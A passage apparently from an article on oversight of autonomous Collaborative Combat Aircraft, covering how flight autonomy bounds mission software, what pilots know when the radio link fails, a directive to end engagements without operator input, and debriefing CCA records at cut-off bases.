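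The split between flight and mission autonomy makes frequent updates easier for pilots to handle. Helfrich explained that the flight autonomy limits what the mission software can do. If those limits stay the same while the tactics change, what the pilot has learned about the limits still applies. The limits protect her from some collisions, but they don't stop a CCA from guarding the wrong side of the formation.

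If the radio link fails, the pilot can no longer see the aircraft's messages or correct it. After 60 seconds without contact, a CCA flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last known position. If she knows that it will finish its lap and then circle at an agreed point, she only has to avoid that route. The engineers' knowledge helps her if they chose a simple rule in advance and an instructor taught it to her. But if she sent the closure just before the link failed, she may not know whether the CCA received it, so she has to stay clear of both the old lap and the new one.

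Under the directive, a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its operators intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

A whole base can also lose contact. Penney wants squadrons to be able to debrief their CCAs in combat when they are cut off from any data centre and the enemy is using radar or jamming modes it had saved for war. Helfrich does not expect to have teams of developers at every base. A squadron with no developers and no outside contact could not get a fault repaired or ask the vendor what caused it, so its pilots would fly with the same software the next morning. Somebody there would need to read the middle tier of records well enough to distinguish a missed message from a bad decision and tell the pilots which orders to avoid giving.
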